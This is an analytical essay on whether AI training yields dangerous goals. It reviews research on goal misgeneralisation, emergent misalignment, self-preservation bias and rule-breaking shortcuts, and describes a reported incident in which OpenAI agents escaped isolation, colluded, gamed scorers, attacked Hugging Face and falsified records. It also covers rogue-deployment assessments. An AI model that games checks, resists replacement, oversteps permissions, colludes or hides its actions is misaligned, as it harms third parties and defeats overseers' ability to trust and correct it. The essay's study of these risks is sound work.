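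Developers train AI systems on many billions of pages, but only evidence that distinguishes acceptable goals from unacceptable ones counts towards the 20 bits. A million polite answers provide no such evidence if an AI with unacceptable goals would have given the same answers. An observation that is 10 per cent more likely if the AI's goals are acceptable than if they are unacceptable provides about 0.14 bits, so 145 independent observations like it would make the odds even. A thousand tests in which the AI can tell that people are watching aren't independent, and they may provide little more evidence than the first test alone.

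Training can also change the odds directly by making acceptable goals more likely to develop. Doubling the odds of such goals 20 times would raise them from one to a million to about even, so the small prior would no longer give us a reason to expect catastrophe. The prior remains important only if training and testing provide very few bits of information about what an AI would do once humans could no longer stop it.

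## What does knowing how AI systems are trained change?

A large language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which developers set at random, so its output is noise at first. In *pretraining*, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and have it predict the next word or piece of a word at each point. An algorithm called *gradient descent* calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made the right word more probable, then moves every parameter a little in the better direction. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

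After many such steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a physics lecture or a villain's speech. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on examples of how they want an assistant to respond. Next, in *reinforcement learning*, the model answers questions or carries out tasks and receives a score for the results, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a reward model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

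The argument should therefore use the probability distribution over what this training process produces, not one over all possible goals. In principle, we could measure that distribution by repeating the process thousands of times with different starting numbers and observing how the resulting AIs behave. This would cost far too much for a leading model, but researchers have done something similar with small networks.

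Gyges adds that every method that currently works needs huge amounts of data, so it would be hard to build a capable AI without giving it a lot of information about people. There are exceptions, such as a system that learns only pure mathematics. Information about people also doesn't guarantee that an AI will have good values, since many values that concern humans would be bad for them.

### Does training resemble lucky guessing?

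Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the training data equally well, and most of the functions that fit would fail on new examples, as noted in the previous section's parody about overfitting. But trained networks usually do well on new examples, so training must favour some solutions over others. This tendency is called *inductive bias*. According to Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers widely believe that gradient descent itself tends to find solutions that generalise to new examples.

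The *volume hypothesis* instead explains good generalisation by the network's design. If we treat each parameter as a dimension, a complete setting of the parameters is a point in *parameter space*, and a behaviour that many settings produce fills a large volume. According to the hypothesis, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more volume than those that don't, so gradient descent is more likely to land on them. If this is right, counting arguments can work after all, provided they count parameter settings and not goals or world states.

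In *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the idea by replacing gradient descent with random guessing. They set more than 10,000 parameters of an image classifier at random, and repeated this until it labelled every training image correctly. The classifier had to tell two kinds of image apart, with between 2 and 32 training images. Some parameter settings fit all the training images but get all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the networks found by guessing did about as well as networks from SGD when the two had similar *loss*, a measure of how far a network's outputs are from the ideal ones. Without that restriction, SGD did much better.

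Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between SGD and random guessing largely to a poor starting point for SGD. They trained 2,000 networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With starting values from the range Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD got 83.6 per cent of new images right and random guessing got 82.8 per cent. These large starting values made SGD almost stop learning as soon as it had fitted the training images. With standard starting values, SGD reached 96.3 per cent and made about a fifth as many mistakes as guessing, which did no better than before. Guessing still did much better than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, so the network's design also contributes something.

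Random guessing becomes impractical with more data. A coin toss for each label would fit 16 examples with two possible labels once in 65,536 tries, but 1,000 such examples only once in about 10³⁰¹. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated what random guessing would find. Their networks sorted handwritten digits into odd and even after training on 10,000 images. They treated two networks as the same function if their labels matched on all 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained a network with SGD a million times and drew a million functions from their approximation of random guessing.

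In both samples, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the results. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the estimated guesses. Under the limit *P* ≤ *k* × *s*, *k* must be more than 10²⁸, because a few tens of functions are such a small share of 10³⁰. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the bias exists before training starts. However, their approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and critics doubt that it describes practical ones.

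Random networks did much worse than SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiments, which used at most 32 training images. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used much more data, and the typical network that fitted it often generalised as well as one from SGD, or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. They studied networks whose parameters can take only two values, which let them estimate how many settings fit the training images and how well those settings do on new ones. For their basic network and ten kinds of handwritten digit, they found these accuracies on new images:

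| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 13.5, and it generally shrank for their other networks too. But the typical random network in the table makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as one trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grows by that measure. For the same network and pictures of clothing, the advantage shrank by both measures. Pakman and colleagues say they aren't trying to model large-scale training, and their results don't show what would happen with a system the size of a chatbot.

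Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied the idea to Pythia 31M, a tiny language model. They moved away from the trained model's parameters in random directions until its behaviour changed noticeably, and used the distances to estimate the volume around it. They estimated that the chance of getting almost the same behaviour from randomly set parameters is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, which compares only settings that fit the training data about equally well.

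Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. It ended up with a smaller volume than a normally trained classifier, as the hypothesis predicts. They don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, but they hope the method might one day help detect scheming. An AI that hides its goals has to store both the goals and the pretence, which might leave it with a smaller volume. But if it can already plan and predict what its trainers want, the pretence might add very little to what it has to store.

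### What does good generalisation say about goals?

There is a mathematical reason why a random draw can generalise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network whose parameters we pick at random from all the settings that fit *n* training examples. Suppose that a smaller network, *w* units wide and *d* layers deep, could give the right answers. We can build the small network into the large one, which is *W* wide and *D* deep, in an enormous number of ways, so settings that behave like the small network fill most of the volume. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of new examples that the random pick gets wrong is, with high probability, at most about

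*wdWD* / *n*.

If the small network is 10 wide and 3 deep and the large one is 100 wide and 10 deep, the numerator is 30,000. Even ignoring the constants, the limit is useful only with many more than 30,000 examples. Each tenfold increase in examples divides the limit by ten.

This is encouraging about learning in general, but "right" here means matching the training labels. If the labels come from people who slightly prefer flattering answers, and a small network could predict their preferences, then by the theorem we should expect the trained network to flatter. Random mistakes in the labels are less of a problem. Madhow and Wang prove that a network that has to fit some wrong labels can still mostly follow the true rule, though their limit on its error rises with the number of wrong labels.

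The new examples must also come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose an AI behaves badly in at most one in a million situations from that source, and one in a billion gives it a real chance to take control. The AI could take control every time it had the chance and still stay within the one-in-a-million limit. If such a chance never came up in training, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

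Pretraining also affects which behaviours a small change to a model's parameters can produce. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the parameters of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of these changes improved performance at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Most of the altered models were better at one task and worse at others. A majority vote among the best 50 altered models often worked as well as standard reinforcement learning, although some of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

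Random guessing can therefore work after pretraining, even though it is hopeless from scratch. Gan and Isola saw the same pattern in a small network that predicted curves. When they pretrained it on several kinds of curve, random changes to the network produced a variety of plausible continuations, but when they pretrained it only on straight lines, the changes produced little variety. Human writing contains kind people, liars and tyrants, so small changes to a model pretrained on it may likewise produce many different characters. That could make both good and bad characters easy to bring out. But Gan and Isola measured abilities, not goals, and the other experiments in this section measured only whether networks gave correct answers.

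### Many goals can explain the same behaviour

An AI's behaviour in training is compatible with many goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to their book that different goals could lead an AI to enjoy acting nice in some situations but would lead to very different behaviour in others. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an AI learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal in new ones.

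Training can even favour the wrong goal. Suppose human raters judge a million answers and predictably misjudge 2 per cent of them, for example because confident answers sound correct. An AI that tries to give correct answers loses reward on those 20,000 answers, while one that tries to please the raters earns it. Gradient descent then pushes the AI towards pleasing the raters, even though the developers wanted correct answers.

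In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argued that capabilities will generalise further than good goals. There is one right answer to how strong a bridge is, and if an AI gets it wrong, the bridge may fall down. Training against such failures will correct the false belief. But many different goals are consistent with a perfect understanding of the world, so an AI that wants the wrong thing may predict everything correctly, and nothing in the world would reveal the mistake.

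Gyges calls this a better argument than the ones about the size of mind space, but still a counting argument, because Yudkowsky's appeal to "unbounded degrees of freedom" is a claim about how many goals there are. That seems only partly right, since errors of fact and errors of value would still get different feedback even if there were only two possible goals. But developers do give feedback on values, and they can correct a bad goal whenever it leads to behaviour they recognise as bad. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for goals that don't visibly affect the AI's behaviour until it can no longer be corrected.

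Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that we could cast doubt on anyone's motives in this way. Many goals could explain why a co-worker brings homemade cookies to the office, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but we don't take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay begins by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world.

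The comparison with a co-worker shows that we shouldn't treat every goal that fits the evidence as equally likely. But we trust the co-worker partly because we know so much about other people, including how rarely they poison their colleagues. We have no record of how AIs behave once humans can't stop them, so we have to rely on what we know about their training, which is less informative.

### Ice cream and peacocks

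Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that training produces unexpected goals is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more surviving offspring, which led to a taste for sweet and fatty food. An observer would have found it hard to predict that humans would love ice cream, or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Humans also use contraception, although natural selection "trained" them to reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be about as hard to predict from its training.

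Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, a process that could unsurprisingly produce odd results. They think gradient descent is more like the way a person learns. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

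The analogy with evolution has a serious weakness, because our ancestors could not be told what evolution was selecting for, while developers can give an AI millions of examples of the behaviour they want. But this finer control helps only where the training signal distinguishes between goals. If two goals lead to the same outputs on every training example, they earn the same score, and the score doesn't push gradient descent towards either one, however many parameters it can adjust. Which goal develops then depends on inductive bias.

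The moneylending example has a similar limit. Children are born with brains that evolved to pick up the norms of those around them, and an AI may not learn values the same way. Still, the example shows that learning can produce lasting values that closely match what the teachers intended, which is more than the evolution analogy suggests.

The replies to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum include a partial defence of Yudkowsky and Soares. One commenter argued that human goals diverged from evolution's "target" only once humans became highly capable, so good behaviour in today's limited systems may not last. Such a change could be hard to predict. Another thought that asking whether AI preferences are alien was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. The argument would then still face the problem from the earlier discussion of fragile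 values, that only some differences between minds are harmful.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that developers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and the time after, and say that methods tested in the first period must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. AIs will probably pass through a similar stage, in which they can sometimes resist control but people can still correct them. Barnett and colleagues also point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding problems and fixing them.

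A long intermediate stage would be valuable because failures during it would provide evidence that training alone can't. It would help less with an AI that behaves well only while people can still correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this problem with a story about captive dragons that wait until they are all fully grown before attacking. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so we can't learn from them whether growing up slowly would make them safer. That is a fair objection to the story, but it doesn't rule out an AI that waits until people can no longer correct it.

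### Understanding values and holding them

Language models can answer most everyday questions about what people would want. Older discussions of AI risk often involved a machine that took an instruction too literally, such as one that cured a disease by killing the patients. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that *language agents* reduce this danger. In these systems, a language model does the reasoning, and the goals, beliefs and plans are stored as ordinary text. Developers can write a goal in English and rely on the model to understand it as a person would, and they can read the agent's plans to see what it is doing.

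In another 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of the reply about evolution, argued that GPT-4 had made an important part of the problem easier. He said earlier writers had expected it to be hard to build something that people could use to score outcomes roughly as a thoughtful person would, and a language model could now come close. Developers could use its judgements to train other systems, instead of trying to write down everything people value. He didn't claim that the earlier writers had expected AIs never to understand human values.

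Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, so it corrects the model's mistakes about what people value just as it corrects mistakes about other subjects. A model that misunderstands why a character in a story is angry will predict the next line badly. But an AI could use the same knowledge to help people or to manipulate them.

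Training couldn't make an AI pursue what people want if nothing in the AI represented it, and pretraining has largely removed that obstacle. Pretraining also undermines the picture of developers having to find one tiny target in a vast space without guidance, because the AI has already learned much about what people want. But an AI that uses a good model of human approval as its goal may still search for outcomes that exploit the model's mistakes, as in the experiments with reward models.

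Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case is strongest if the written goal actually guides the agent. But language agents have also changed since 2023, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train models directly on long tasks. This training can give a model tendencies that nobody wrote down and that might conflict with its instructions. To find out whether a model has such tendencies, developers have to observe it in situations where following the instructions and earning a high score require different actions.

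## What have trained AI systems shown about their goals and the means they use?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of which of two goals an AI agent had learned from playing CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. After training, the researchers moved the coin. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

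Their other agents made similar mistakes. One learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a different game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. Once keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

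Going right, heading for the corner, chasing yellow things and collecting keys were all correlated with reward in training, and a goal picked at random from all possible goals would hardly ever be one of them. Step 3 of the argument, that nothing aims the AI at the acceptable region, therefore doesn't describe these agents well, because training aimed them at something close to what the researchers wanted.

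An AI whose goal matches the intended one throughout training may give the intended goal no weight elsewhere. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), once the coin had moved, the trained agent didn't seek it out and kept moving right past it. The agent still got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it partly wanted the coin.

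Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two probabilities for the path an agent takes. The first averages the path's probability across the goals an agent might pursue, and the second averages it across fixed rules of movement. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a 99.99 per cent probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that went to where its target used to be, and about 7 per cent for one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation needs a prior over goals, and they admit that a useful one is generally hard to define.

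A little variety in training corrected much of the error. The agent did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

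The researchers could fix the problem because they knew which two goals to tell apart and could build levels that distinguished them. It would be much harder to distinguish an AI that accepts human control from one waiting for a chance to escape it. Developers would need training situations in which escape looked possible to the AI but wasn't, and a capable AI might recognise them as tests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

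Unlike the game-playing agents, which started with no knowledge of the world, language models have a lot of it before they are fine-tuned, and errors in their training can affect their behavior much more widely. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

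*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports what happened when researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

The researchers then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and used it to steer the altered model. Two versions of this method raised honesty to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, higher than in the original model, and reduced the rate of misaligned answers by up to about half, to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

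The model seems to have moved towards a kind of bad behaviour that it could already represent, perhaps that of one of the many characters in its training text. If losing its good behaviour had left it with a random goal, we would have little reason to expect a pattern from the original model to help so much. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give further evidence that the change isn't random. The misalignment was broad but uneven, and they could use the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring it out. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow examples just as well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example.

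These results are evidence against the idea that a trained AI's goals are drawn at random, but they also suggest that inductive bias can turn a narrow mistake in training into broadly bad behavior. Developers might supply the bad examples by accident, for instance by rewarding a model for programs that cheat on their tests. In these studies, however, experimenters deliberately chose harmful data and mostly measured what the models wrote in answer to questions. A model that gives bad advice in two answers out of five isn't necessarily pursuing any goal, and it may not be seeking control.

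### Do AI systems fail in a consistent direction?

An optimiser with the wrong goal pushes the world the same way again and again. A system that makes different mistakes each time is more like the robot that falls over. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

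A model's error is *bias* if it always picks the same wrong answer to a question, and *variance* if it picks a different answer each time. *Incoherence* here is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when none is.

Researchers asked several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the same questions about science, programming and AI safety at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. The difficulty of the questions didn't fully explain this, because when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question, its errors were more incoherent, though it was about as accurate. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest.

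Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would weaken step 1 of the argument, because an AI that can't pursue one goal for long is unlikely to take control of the planet. But incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If squared bias falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and variance from 0.2 to 0.08, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though both kinds of error have fallen substantially.

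Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. With a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers would cut incoherence from 75 to 23 per cent. They point out that an AI acting in the world often can't try the same action ten times, though it might correct itself in other ways.

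Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, so training rewarded nearly the same thing that testing measured. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may come closer to doing exactly that. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would account for most of the error as other errors shrink. We can therefore learn little from their results about an AI that is good at pursuing a badly chosen proxy.

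They offer one theoretical reason for expecting incoherence: systems that optimise a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems that change over time. They infer that AIs won't become optimisers without considerable effort. Like the argument about world states, this argument counts possibilities, but it supports the opposite conclusion. It has the same weakness, because developers don't pick systems at random, and they do make considerable efforts to train AIs that can finish long tasks.

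### Can developers train bad tendencies away?

If training can make a model worse in many ways at once, it may also be able to repair several faults with little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to repair ten failures, one at a time, in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score.

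The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests of the same failure. If a method brought no improvement on one of the tests, it scored zero overall. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, use test questions, or keep a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held in simulated conversations of one to five turns, in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't generalise. The CoinRun agents had a similar problem, because a narrow measure let them learn the wrong lesson.

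In an early trial on a leading system, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The unfinished version had already received some training of this kind, so the 2,400 examples didn't produce good behaviour on their own. But if acceptable behaviour were a tiny target that training could hit only by luck, such a small correction shouldn't work so well.

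These results bear on step 3. They show that developers can move a model towards the behaviour they want when they can measure that behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can optimise against a failure they can't test for. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, because much alignment research is hard to judge. Developers would then be confident in an AI that they had failed to align, even if no AI had tried to deceive them. Fixed tests reduce this risk for known failures, but not for an AI that would behave differently once humans couldn't stop it.

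The automated researchers also broke the rules themselves in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. In others, it copied the tests' format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that a reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating. But an agent whose job is to make another AI safer can find it useful to mislead the people checking its work.

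### Shortcuts that the rules forbid

Instrumental convergence predicts behaviour such as resisting shutdown, but this is difficult to test for. In one experiment, language models working through maths problems received a message that they would be shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that they sometimes interfered with the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Later analysis suggested that much of this came from ambiguous instructions, because the models had also been told to finish the problems.

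Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove such ambiguities. They regard earlier tests, including InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, as fairly narrow. Their own benchmark has seven realistic office tasks, like keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without permission. Some shortcuts involve gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so an agent has to find it in the files and tools.

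They ran ten models through eight versions of every task, three times each. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. How often they did so depended heavily on the situation:

| Situation | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
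| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved procedure is blocked | 17.6% |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents rarely took it unless it helped with the task. This supports the central idea of instrumental convergence, that agents adopt such means because they are useful. In most cases, the agent had tried the approved procedure first. In the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team when it got stuck, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

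The agents weren't following a plan to gain power, and most models seldom broke the rules. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, and each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, but with no cases in 168 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That rate would matter for a system that carries out millions of tasks.

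In a small follow-up, reminding the Gemini models of the rules cut their shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle worked equally well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that an AI may also hold back because it suspects it is being tested. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly showed such a suspicion, but a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

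A different kind of test gives much higher figures. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points higher. Each model answered 1,000 cases twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. Its *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which it defended the old system when playing the old one but recommended the new system when playing the new one.

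Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent, and the highest was nearly 78 per cent. When playing the old system, the models often brought up the cost of switching, but they dismissed that cost when playing the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of only 3.5 per cent, so a capable model needn't show this bias. Extra reasoning reduced the bias. In one model, turning reasoning off raised the rate from 41.6 to 85.6 per cent.

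This is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it may seem, because the researchers assigned the roles and a model may argue for whichever side it is given. That would explain its answers in both roles even if it had no goal of surviving. The models also only gave recommendations, whereas the agents in the office tasks acted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

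OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

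The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they expected it to help them cheat and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so on a small scale. The reasons they gave were always about fooling the scorer, not people, although OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat.

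This is the clearest evidence so far that a modest goal can lead AI systems to dangerous means. Passing an exercise is about as limited an aim as making 32 paperclips, yet the agents sought information, access, allies and ways to hide what they had done. As in the office tasks, the agents began to misbehave when no legitimate route worked. They also pursued a single project for days, which doesn't fit the view that AI failures are random accidents.

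But the attack isn't evidence that AI goals are drawn at random. The agents' goal was to pass their tests, which is close to what training rewards, and they seem to have learned a proxy for the task OpenAI had set. The number of agents also adds little to the evidence, because they were copies of a few models and influenced one another.

Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. They often had little to lose, since many had almost used up their time or believed they were already disqualified. Still, the agents' behavior weakens the hope that several AIs would keep one another in check. Most of the agents joined a forbidden project even though they had separate tasks and no instructions to cooperate.

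The agents weren't uncontrollable in the sense of step 1. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and many of their runs had already ended the day before for reasons METR doesn't know. METR wasn't asked to assess the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that date. It also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

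### How close are AI systems to escaping control?

Before the attack, METR had assessed a related risk, that AIs at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR judged that these AIs plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

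Developers also assess their own systems. Anthropic, for example, wrote a Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version. Such reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its study of the four companies the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, but any of the four could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove private information about themselves. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

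A small rogue deployment would fall far short of the prepotence that step 1 requires. METR asked only whether some agents could keep running unnoticed inside a company. But an AI that people could no longer find or switch off would have more time to gain the resources and allies it lacked at the start.
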